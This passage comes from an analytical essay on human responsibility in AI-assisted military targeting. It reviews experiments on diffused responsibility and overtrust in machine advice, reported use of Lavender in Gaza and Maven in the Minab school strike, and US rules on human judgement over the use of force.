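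In their 2025 reply, Schwarz and Renic deny that critics think soldiers are mostly good, and they accuse Heller of comparing real humans with imagined machines. One of his figures for object recognition, 94.78 percent, comes from a company's own material. Another, nearly 95 percent, comes from a promotional video for a product that finds concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither figure measures how software would perform in a bombed city. Schwarz and Renic also describe AI-assisted targeting in which one person may approve up to 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each, less than the clinic's analyst had. Better software would weaken their objection about accuracy but wouldn't give that person more time to think. Heller answered the symposium on his article with *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

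This dispute is mostly about whether humans or machines would kill fewer civilians. Testing the claim that felt burden restrains killing means comparing two people who use the same tool and differ only in how heavily they feel the decision. Heller's argument doesn't settle that comparison. Even if people are badly biased, as he says, the burdened person might still be less biased than the other, and he could be wrong about machines even if both people made the same mistakes. Of the biases he lists, anchoring matters most for the clinic, because the analyst first encountered the building as a suspected weapons store. Nobody in this debate shows whether a heavier burden would help an analyst abandon that first impression.

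### Experiments on divided action

In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, another person, who was secretly working for Milgram, pressed the shock switch while the volunteer did other tasks that kept the session going. Thirty-seven of the 40 volunteers, about 93 percent, stayed to the end, compared with about 65 percent in the standard version, in which volunteers pressed the switch themselves.

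Only the crew fired, so most people in the clinic's chain had a part like that of Milgram's volunteers, who left the switch to someone else. But it isn't clear why the volunteers stayed. They may have felt less of the burden, or they may equally have thought that refusing was pointless while someone else was willing to press the switch.

Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied this second explanation in an experiment with real mice, published in 2020 as *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. Some people decided alone whether to take money and let a mouse die or give up the money and save it. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and eight mice died if even one member chose the money. More people chose the money in the groups. Falk, Neuber and Szech attribute this largely to people's beliefs about whether their own choice would make a difference. Such a belief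 doesn't require numbness, since someone who would hate to kill a mouse might still take the money after concluding that the mice will die anyway.

In this experiment, the mice died if even one person was willing to kill them. Refusing would have achieved much more in the clinic's chain, where the analyst, the commander or the crew could each have saved the clinic by refusing. The analyst might still have made a similar mistake by passing a doubtful site because they believed the commander would catch it. If so, the force could correct that belief by telling analysts how rarely commanders remove anything, which would be easier than changing how analysts feel.

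*The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), by Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo, studies people whose work really does kill. It compares American prison staff who carry out executions with staff who support the condemned and the families, and with guards who take no part. Execution teams can divide the work so finely that an officer only straps down one leg. Team members were the most inclined to disclaim personal responsibility and to see the prisoners as less than human, and support staff were the least inclined. This fits step 1, although people who already thought this way may have been readier to join an execution team. The study can't test step 2, because a court had already decided who would die, so even an officer who felt the full weight of the execution had no mistaken target to catch.

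Nils Köbis and colleagues tested how delegating to machines affects honesty in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). Participants earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Roughly three-quarters were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, so that cheating required spelling out the lie. When they only had to set the machine a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12 to 16 percent were honest.

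People in this experiment cheated most when they could profit without giving an explicitly dishonest instruction. An officer who asks a supplier for a tool that finds "more weapons stores", and leaves the threshold to the engineers, is in a somewhat similar position. The comparison doesn't fit the analyst or the commander, who receive the machine's output and don't give it instructions. Killing someone is also far more serious than lying about a die roll, and most people would need a much stronger motive to do it.

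### AI advice on whether to shoot

A machine's opinion can sway people strongly even when it is worthless. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 volunteers eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, which they could change before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes would mean killing children. The robot admitted that it could be wrong, but the researchers did not tell the volunteers that its opinions were random.

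When the robot disagreed, volunteers reversed 61.9 percent of their decisions about whether to kill. They had identified 72.1 percent of the targets correctly at first, but in the trials where the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41.3 percent. A robot that didn't look human and only displayed its verdict in a text box was almost as persuasive as one with a face and gestures. Targeting software could therefore have the same influence without looking or acting human.

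Dobos and colleagues found no such deference among their 81 Australian cadets. Each cadet controlled a remote gun and watched 12 clips, most about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached friendly troops carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera. The cadets were to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some labels were wrong. Neither correct nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets chose correctly. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but the cadets plainly didn't defer to the labels as Holbrook's volunteers deferred to the robot.

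Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets ignored the labels partly because the instructions had warned them about errors. But Holbrook's robot had also said it could be wrong, and people followed it anyway. A better explanation may be that the cadets could watch the stranger for themselves, whereas Holbrook's volunteers had to rely on memory of a glimpse. The clinic's analyst was between these two cases, with a minute to view an image in which a clinic looked much like a weapons store.

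The cadets' independence didn't prevent dangerous mistakes. For the clearer footage in one set of clips, the researchers' statistical model implies that cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 percent when he had a camera, which means they usually shot him when they shouldn't have. More trust in the correct labels might have prevented some of these mistakes, so teaching staff to distrust software too much can lead to civilian deaths.

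Tossell and colleagues tested advice about values instead of facts. After their three months with a robot or human adviser, the American cadets chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did ten of the 21 with a human. When the adviser switched to recommending that civilians be spared, 28 of these 30 changed again. The robot and the human had similar success with their first recommendation, but with so few cadets, the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction.

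Hardly any cadets wrote that they were just following the adviser. They gave reasons of their own, such as the number of lives saved or the risks that soldiers accept when they join up. Some may have been rationalising. But if their explanations are even roughly accurate, people can change a decision because of advice and still feel that the decision is their own.

### Misplaced trust and missing burden

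Holbrook's experiments are the most alarming of these, but their details suggest that people still care when a machine is involved. Volunteers said they took the task seriously. They were less willing to abandon a judgement that the target was civilian than one that it was an enemy, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. They also gave way to the robot more often if they thought it was intelligent. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 on average and their own 2.85, where 5 meant perfect.

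Someone who cares a great deal about civilians can have a good reason to give way to a machine. Suppose an analyst believes that she is right 65 percent of the time, that the robot is right 80 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree about whether a target is civilian, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the robot is:

(0.80 × 0.35) ÷ (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) = 0.28 ÷ 0.41, or about 68 percent

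Given these beliefs, following the robot is the careful choice. The more the analyst dreads killing a civilian, the more reason she has to follow it. Her mistake is believing that the robot is right 80 percent of the time. If its verdicts are random, its disagreement is no evidence against her own answer, which still has a 65 percent chance of being right.

People who fully feel the burden can therefore still kill wrongly because they misplace their trust in the tool, and a heavier burden might even make them defer to it more. The burden can also be missing without misplaced trust. An officer may know exactly how often the tool is wrong and approve its lists anyway, because the officer cares little about the people in the buildings.

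An investigator can try to distinguish misplaced trust from indifference or pressure from above by asking what the commander believed about the error rate and what changed once the commander learned the truth. If the commander thought one site in 1,000 was wrong and asked for more checks on hearing that it was one in 39, misplaced trust probably explains the earlier approvals. If the commander heard the figure and carried on at the same pace, indifference or pressure from above is more likely. A commander who trusted the tool too much needs accurate figures about it, but showing an indifferent commander the same figures again won't make them careful.

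### The step nobody has tested

Step 1 has the best support of the three. People feel much less responsible under orders and slightly less responsible with AI advice, and execution teams disclaim responsibility more than their colleagues do. Studies by Milgram, Falk and Köbis and their colleagues also provide good evidence that people are more willing to take part in harm or dishonesty when they share the act or delegate it. But these studies don't show that people are more willing because the burden feels lighter, and a different explanation fits the mouse experiment better.

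Step 2 remains untested, because none of these researchers changed how heavily a killing weighed on people while keeping their information, power and trust in the machine the same. The flight-simulator experiment that Cummings reports comes closest, since people who had to justify their decisions showed less automation bias. But they may have been more careful because they expected questions, not because they felt the gravity of what they were doing. Testimony from Gaza can't settle this either, because an officer who felt little and approved quickly may not know whether one caused the other.

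The claim could still be true, since people may check more carefully when they believe a mistake would be terrible and their own doing. But a force that tries to prevent wrongful strikes by making its staff feel worse relies on the least tested part of the argument.

### An experiment on the second step

A force could test step 2 in an exercise, without killing anyone. The main difficulty is to make the burden heavier without also teaching people to spot mistakes. One solution is to teach everyone the same lesson from a past mistake and tell only some of them about its victims:

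1. Give serving analysts and officers 100 target files each, 20 of them wrong, and 60 seconds for each file. Everyone sees the same files and may refuse any site.
2. Tell everyone the tool's true error rate, then ask how often they expect it to be right. Any remaining differences in trust will show up in the answers.
3. Before the task, brief everyone on a real strike that hit a clinic by mistake, including the clues that the analyst missed. At random, choose half of the participants to learn who died and hear from a relative. The other half spend the same time on the damage to the building.
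4. Within each half, again at random, have some people decide alone and others as one of three reviewers. Every reviewer gets the whole file and can block a strike.
5. Make mistakes cost something. Each wrong approval could reduce a real donation towards children's medical care. Falk, Neuber and Szech also used a charity in a second experiment, which again found that people behaved worse in groups.
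6. Afterwards, ask people whether the decisions felt like their own and how serious they seemed. Measure anger and anxiety separately, because hearing from a relative might increase those as well.
7. Count both the wrong sites that people approved and the genuine ones they rejected, so that greater care doesn't get confused with greater reluctance.

The possible explanations for wrongful approvals predict different results:

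| Explanation | Effect of hearing who died | Effect of being one of three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing burden | Fewer wrong approvals | More wrong approvals, but mainly among people who didn't hear who died |
| Misplaced trust | Little change | Little change, since wrong approvals depend on how accurate people think the tool is |
| Expecting someone else to catch the mistake | Little change | More wrong approvals, whether or not people heard who died |

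More than one explanation may be true, so the results could be a mixture. The researchers should also repeat the task a month later, because participants who have just heard from a grieving relative can guess what the researchers hope to see. An effect that fades within a week would also be of little use at a targeting desk.

Suppose that people approve half of the wrong sites on average, as the clinic's analyst did, and that individuals' underlying rates typically differ from this average by about 15 percentage points. With about 110 participants, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the approval rate from 50 to 40 percent among those briefed on who died. To find out whether the briefing also cancels the effect of sharing the decision, they would need about 440.

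In the clinic's chain, a fall from 50 to 40 percent would mean four wrong strikes a day instead of five. A second minute for each check would have reduced them to two. Unlike the extra minute, the briefing would also distress some analysts who already can't sleep, because they would hear from the relative too.

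## Applying the tests to Gaza and Iran

Nobody has run that experiment. Evidence about real strikes comes instead from testimony, leaks and a few official statements, and two recent campaigns have produced a good deal of it. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers say they used software called Lavender to help choose people to kill. In Iran, American missiles hit a primary school on the first day of a war in which the American military used AI to find targets. For both campaigns, an assessor can ask who knew what, who could have stopped the killing, what those involved say they felt, and who has answered for it.

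### How officers say they used Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in Gaza. The magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the article in April 2024, six months after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel. All six are anonymous, and outsiders can't check their accounts against the military's logs.

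By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It learned the characteristics of known members and looked for them in other people. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit lists clues that such a system could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. The list of potential targets peaked at about 37,000 names.

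In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence against the man and find out where he lived and when he was there. After the October attack, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as this kind of target, which was too many for the old method. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. From then on, the sources said, officers were to treat its choices almost as orders and didn't have to look at the evidence behind them. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it was a man's.

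If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it shouldn't have been there. The real number may have been higher, because officers moved the threshold, and a sample that staff checked at one threshold is a poor guide to the error rate at another. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, and that superiors shouted at them to bring more. At some settings, the list included many police officers and civil defence staff.

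More time alone would have helped very little, because the officers would have spent it confirming more carefully that the targets were men. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at twenty seconds each and about 617 hours at a full minute each. Fifty officers could have covered the difference in roughly one extra working day each. If properly reviewing the evidence takes an hour per name, a hundred officers would have needed about 46 eight-hour days to get through the list. One of the sources defended the short checks by saying that in war there isn't time to build a case against every junior militant. He was right that it would have taken a lot of time, but the army had created this workload itself by deciding to go after people it had never previously thought worth bombing in their homes.

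### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected the central claims in a reply to the *Guardian*. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system the officers discussed as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that appearing in it doesn't make anyone a confirmed target. Its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike separately.

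Parts of both accounts could be true. A rule can require an independent examination while officers spend only 20 seconds on it, and a database works as a list of nominations if officers bomb the people in it. But the denial that any system tries to predict who is a militant is incompatible with a score from 1 to 100. Besides testimony, Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the same unit's data science centre described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants and choosing a threshold. The lecturer was discussing an operation in 2021, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. The footage is good evidence that the military had such a tool, but it doesn't show how carefully officers checked its output two years after that operation.

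Abraham says in +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that the *New York Times* later confirmed the casualty limits. In an article carried by the NZ Herald and based on more than a dozen interviews, people familiar with the military's practices, including soldiers in the war, also said the military had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept.

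### Software errors and casualty limits

According to two of Abraham's sources, the army decided in the first weeks that officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior militant Lavender had marked. It had previously allowed no civilian deaths for someone of that rank. It several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander. Officers preferred to bomb the men at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. They used unguided bombs on the junior militants to save the more expensive guided ones.

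Lavender proposed the man as a target, a system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when he had gone home, and another program estimated how many other people were in the house. Abraham reports that these estimates were inaccurate, and that the bomb sometimes killed a family when the man was out, because nobody had checked at the last moment. But somebody in command, not a program, chose the number 20, and that person would have faced much the same moral question even if Lavender's list had been right every time.

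Suppose, as an invented example, that a force bombs the homes of 100 men its software has marked as junior militants. Ten of the men aren't militants, and every strike kills the man and five civilians with him. The strikes therefore kill 510 people who weren't militants, the ten men and 500 others. Perfect software would have spared 60 of them by ruling out ten of the homes, but the other 450 would still have died. If the force had instead refused to bomb junior militants among their families, it would have spared the 500 even with every software error uncorrected.

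But the limits and the software worked together. Without automation, the army could hardly have marked tens of thousands of people, and some of those interviewed for the NZ Herald article thought this capacity made the looser limits possible. A limit on each strike also doesn't limit the total. Twenty civilians for each of 37,000 targets would be 740,000 people, nearly a third of Gaza's population. Nobody suggests the army planned for that, but Abraham says that when he put a similar calculation to his sources, they often agreed it followed from the policy.

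### "The machine did it coldly"

In the most quoted testimony about feeling, B. said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He meant this partly as praise. He explained that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical method much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is close to Arkin's argument that machines could fight more lawfully because they feel no anger.

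The words also fit the brake claim, since someone who finds it easier to approve strikes may approve more of them. But B. doesn't say he would have refused any name if the work had been harder on him. When he explains the pace of the bombing, he talks about pressure from his superiors. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise attributes the hurried checks to automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts, all of which can affect people who do feel the weight of the killing.

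Other officers did have misgivings. One was very surprised to be told to bomb a house to kill such an unimportant soldier, and called such people "garbage targets". Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, was bothered that its training data counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. In the podcast, Abraham describes a range of reactions among military sources who had served in the same system. Some feel guilt or are appalled by what they saw, some see nothing wrong with what they are doing, and many are in between.

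This counts against a strong version of the brake claim, on which people who feel the burden stop, but not against a weaker one. We don't know when the officers who felt guilty began to feel that way or whether they approved fewer names than the others, and anyone who felt guilty early enough to refuse the work would have had less to tell a journalist. Guilt did lead some of them to talk. The public learned about the 20-second checks from people inside the system, though the ones who were proud of their work talked too.

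Abraham also says that many of the officers and pilots he regards as politically moderate needed a military objective, and once they had one, they could accept almost any harm to civilians in pursuing it. If he is right, a name from Lavender gave them that objective as well as saving them effort. An officer who thought this way might feel fully responsible for killing the militant and hardly think about the man's children.

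It is harder to say who has answered for these deaths. Anonymity allowed the officers to speak, but it leaves the families with nobody to question. Abraham replies that he is a journalist, not a prosecutor, and that the testimony also implicates well-known leaders. Lawyers have used +972's investigations to try to hold Israel to account at The Hague. The IDF says that it examines "exceptional incidents" thoroughly. But if officers killed 20 people under a rule that allowed 20, the incident wasn't exceptional, and investigators looking for departures from the rules would have no reason to examine it.

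### AI in the American campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project, and the data company Palantir now builds it. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

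Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is one part of Maven (Defense One, 2026). The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it doesn't directly create targets. The two outlets may mean different things by "target", since a program that ranks sites already on file could be said to suggest targets without creating any.

Amnesty International USA cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed by 7 April, 383 of them children. Almost a third of those children seem to have died in one place on the first morning.

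### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 that morning, a Tomahawk missile, and by some accounts two, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the death toll at 175 or more. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council later counted 157 dead, including 123 children, 15 of whom were six years old, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

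The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website.

By 11 March, American military investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. The *New York Times* reported that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. An official told The Intercept (2026) that the military had mistaken the school for part of the base, and called this a "targeting error". The missile therefore hit the building the Americans had aimed at.

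Later reports describe two chances to prevent this. The first came in 2019, when an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it. The Decoder, summarising the *Los Angeles Times*, writes that nobody saw the note because the computer systems didn't share information. The analyst had been as careful as anyone could hope, but it made no difference because the people who drew up the strike list in 2026 never received the warning.

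The second chance came just before the war. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) reports that senior officers had also received messages that the intelligence behind the list was years old, and that two of the sources said they didn't want to delay the lists at the start of the war.

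If the sources are right, those officers didn't know that one of the buildings was a school, but they did know that the records were too old to rely on. They were much like a commander who knows that one approved site in 39 is wrong. This weakens the excuse of ignorance, though it doesn't settle how much blame they deserve. An assessor would also have to ask what harm a delay could have done. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report. Missiles that are ready to fire are a good reason for haste, but only in attacking the places where they might be. The officers could have hit those first and held back the older entries for a day.

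The officers who prepared the coordinates may have a better excuse. Semafor's sources thought people with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it, unless someone compared a current satellite photograph with an older one. The comparison would have shown new walls and a separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

### What AI did in Minab

Officials have confirmed that Maven helped choose targets in the campaign. They haven't confirmed that it had any part in choosing the school. When reporters asked Central Command in March, it declined to comment because of the investigation.

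The main allegation, reported by Bloomberg, is that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed too much reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises their account under a headline that goes further than they did.

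On the other side, Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, most of the question remains open, because a human also made the final decision about the clinic.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. If Maven recommended the school because an old record called it a naval building, the software passed on a human error. People may then have relied too much on AI by taking its recommendation as a sign that someone had recently checked the site. But nobody outside the investigation knows whether Maven nominated the building, ranked it or only displayed it, or what the officers who approved it thought the software had verified. CNN's sources say that software gave the correct warning and people overrode it, which would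 make it harder to blame the machine.

Oliverio reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate its output. This warning describes Minab better than the fear of a machine that decides by itself. Checking one building against a recent photograph isn't difficult, but the officers had a long list, and checking every old entry would have delayed it.

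### Who has answered for Minab

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school. President Trump nevertheless suggested at first that Iran was responsible. On 10 March, the White House said the Pentagon would publish a full report. According to Egypt Independent, an independent investigator's findings reached Central Command in April. An official later blamed the delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* reports that Trump replied, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty," when later asked whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable.

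Members of Congress demanded the complete investigation in a letter of 13 July, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published. They noted that, if the reported death toll is correct, this would be the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. In a letter that Senator Kaine's office (2026) released, they asked how analysts can report doubts about a target, what happens after they do, and why the school stayed on the list for years after a warning. These are good questions because they concern decisions made long before the missile was launched. In October, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff that the nearly finished report would not be released until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

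In September the UN mission concluded, on a standard of "reasonable grounds", that the American strike was indiscriminate and amounted to a war crime, and it rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission had written to Washington three times and received no reply. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding concerns a state and doesn't convict any officer. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, a charge that doesn't depend on anyone having known about the school.

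Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and begun to use AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, although the military hadn't officially accepted responsibility. Software that compares new images with old records could well have caught this error. But an organisation's equivalent of guilt would include an admission, and the military has changed its procedures without making one. Its handling of a less publicised strike, on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd, may reveal more. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Lamerd strike was also a war crime.

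### The roles in each case

The tables set out what each group apparently knew and could have changed. The first follows Abraham's sources, whose account the Israeli military disputes.

| Gaza | Knowledge | Power | What they have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who trained and adjusted Lavender | That the training data included civil defence workers | Could change the data and the threshold | One source close to the team was bothered by the data |
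| Those who approved its general use | That about one name in ten was wrong | Could require officers to look at the evidence | The military denies using such a system |
| Those who set the casualty limits | How many civilians a strike might kill | Could lower the limits or forbid strikes on homes | The military says it weighs each strike separately |
| Officers who passed the names | The error rate, but little about each man | Could question a name, at an unknown cost to themselves | Some felt guilt, others saw no problem, and B. found it easier |

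The second follows the leaks and preliminary findings about Minab.

| Iran | Knowledge | Power | What they have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | That the site had changed | Could flag it, but perhaps not correct the target record | Nothing public beyond the note |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Supplied the outdated data | Could update it | Nothing public about its own part |
| Officers who prepared the coordinates | Possibly only the old record | Could ask for a comparison of photographs | Investigators interviewed service members, but the results are secret |
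| Senior commanders | That the intelligence was years old, according to CNN's sources | Could delay the lists | Cooper called the investigation complex |
| Officials who cut civilian-protection staff | Unknown | Could keep the staff | Hegseth said, "we never target civilians" |

Neither case supports the claim that no one is responsible. In Gaza, if the officers are telling the truth, people knew the error rate, chose the threshold and set the number of civilians they would kill. They are no less responsible because a machine made the killing easier to bear. In Minab, nobody in the chain has said publicly what they felt, but the warnings still point to people who should explain themselves. The families there face the public accountability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, because there are plenty of people to ask but the government hasn't published their answers.

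The evidence claim holds up better in Gaza. B.'s ease fits with how little officers considered the individual men. But he had thought about the method, and he had a reason for preferring it to the judgement of grieving soldiers. His lack of feeling about each name is a sign that he didn't weigh each name, but it doesn't show that he had weighed nothing. The 20 seconds are much stronger evidence, and they would be just as strong if he had wept throughout. The claim can't be tested in Minab until somebody publishes the interviews.

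For the brake claim, it helps to ask of each death what a more burdened person in the same post could have done:

- A family in Gaza died beside a correctly identified junior militant. The casualty limit explains this death better than any officer's mood. A burdened officer might have refused, but the person with the most power to prevent it was whoever set the limit.
- A man died because he had inherited a militant's phone. The software's error explains how he got onto the list, and the rule that officers needn't look at the evidence explains why he stayed on it. An officer who dreaded killing the wrong man might have looked anyway, so a missing burden could have contributed.
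- A family died while the militant was elsewhere. Haste is the obvious explanation, since a last check could have saved them.
- The children in Minab died because of a stale record. An anguished officer with the same record and no new photograph would probably have prepared the same coordinates.

The senior American commanders are the hardest to classify. They had a warning and the power to act on it, and acting would only have meant a delay. They may not have pictured what might now be inside a building that nobody had checked for years, and might have accepted the delay if they had. Or they may have pictured it clearly and still thought that speed would save more lives. "Expediency" could describe either case. Investigators have already interviewed service members involved in the strike. If they asked the commanders what they had expected to happen when the checks were skipped, the unpublished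 report may contain better evidence on the brake claim than any experiment so far.

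## Making human approval a real decision

The commanders who skipped the checks before Minab apparently had the power to wait and didn't use it. The officers who approved each of Lavender's names in 20 seconds could hardly have made a real decision about the men. If a force wants human approval to prevent wrongful strikes, it has to arrange the work so that whoever approves a site can tell a clinic from a weapons store and can stop a strike on the clinic.

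### Tracking and tracing

This aim is usually called meaningful human control, the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force for it to count as their decision. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into debates about autonomous weapons in 2013. According to *Beyond Killer Robots*, a human who is formally "in the loop" must also be able to understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens and step in when something goes wrong, and it must be possible to hold that person responsible for the outcome.

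Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapt a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a whole system of people and machines, and set two conditions:

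1. Tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts give these people a reason not to attack, the system should behave differently.
2. Tracing. Someone involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that other people may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

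The force in the invented strike had every reason not to bomb a clinic, but its chain failed at tracking because it treated the clinic as it would have treated a weapons store. Over the whole day the chain did somewhat better, since the analyst removed five of the ten wrong sites. Tracking therefore comes in degrees, and the share of wrong sites an analyst removes is a rough measure of it.

The chain fails the tracing condition if the commander thought the analyst decided, the analyst thought the commander did, and nobody else saw the strikes as their doing. It meets the condition if the officer who set the pace knew the error rate and accepted responsibility for it. So a chain can meet both conditions to some extent even if the person who presses "approve" contributes nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend this, because they want to allow for control by designers and planners.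 A force that relies on approval as a safeguard should also check whether the approver personally meets the tracing condition.

Neither condition guarantees that a strike is right. According to Abraham's sources, officers in Gaza were allowed to kill up to 20 civilians along with one junior militant. A chain that applied this limit perfectly would respond very well to the reasons of whoever set it. One could object that those weren't the relevant moral reasons, but that is an argument about what an army may do rather than who controls it.

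### What the rules require

American policy avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the government has called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every case. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship from missiles leaves less time for thought than a planned strike on a building. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the wording ambiguous when it revised the directive. An officer cannot tell from the directive whether 60 seconds of review is appropriate.

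The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that finds and ranks possible targets can still count as semi-autonomous if the operator makes the final choice. But the directive doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so it most likely doesn't cover software that runs at a headquarters and fires nothing, like the tool that nominated the clinic. It does cover the missile, which would probably comply because a person had selected the building. The time that person spent looking at the file doesn't affect how the directive classifies the weapon.

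The directive's rules for displays have the same limit. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing, which actions are theirs, and how to switch functions on and off, but the screen doesn't have to show who may be inside a building. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after anyone fires a weapon, as in Iran, which challenges definitions centred on the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington research institute, would treat the software that links finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring the clinic's tool under the directive.

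A revision may settle this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced one, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide. The memorandum also says that commanders and heads of agencies remain "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of American citizens, so it doesn't protect families bombed by American forces.

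The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against this policy, though agencies may grant waivers of up to a year. An assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people see the contract rule as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The two fell out publicly in February 2026 over limits that Anthropic wanted on military uses of Claude, including its use in fully autonomous weapons.

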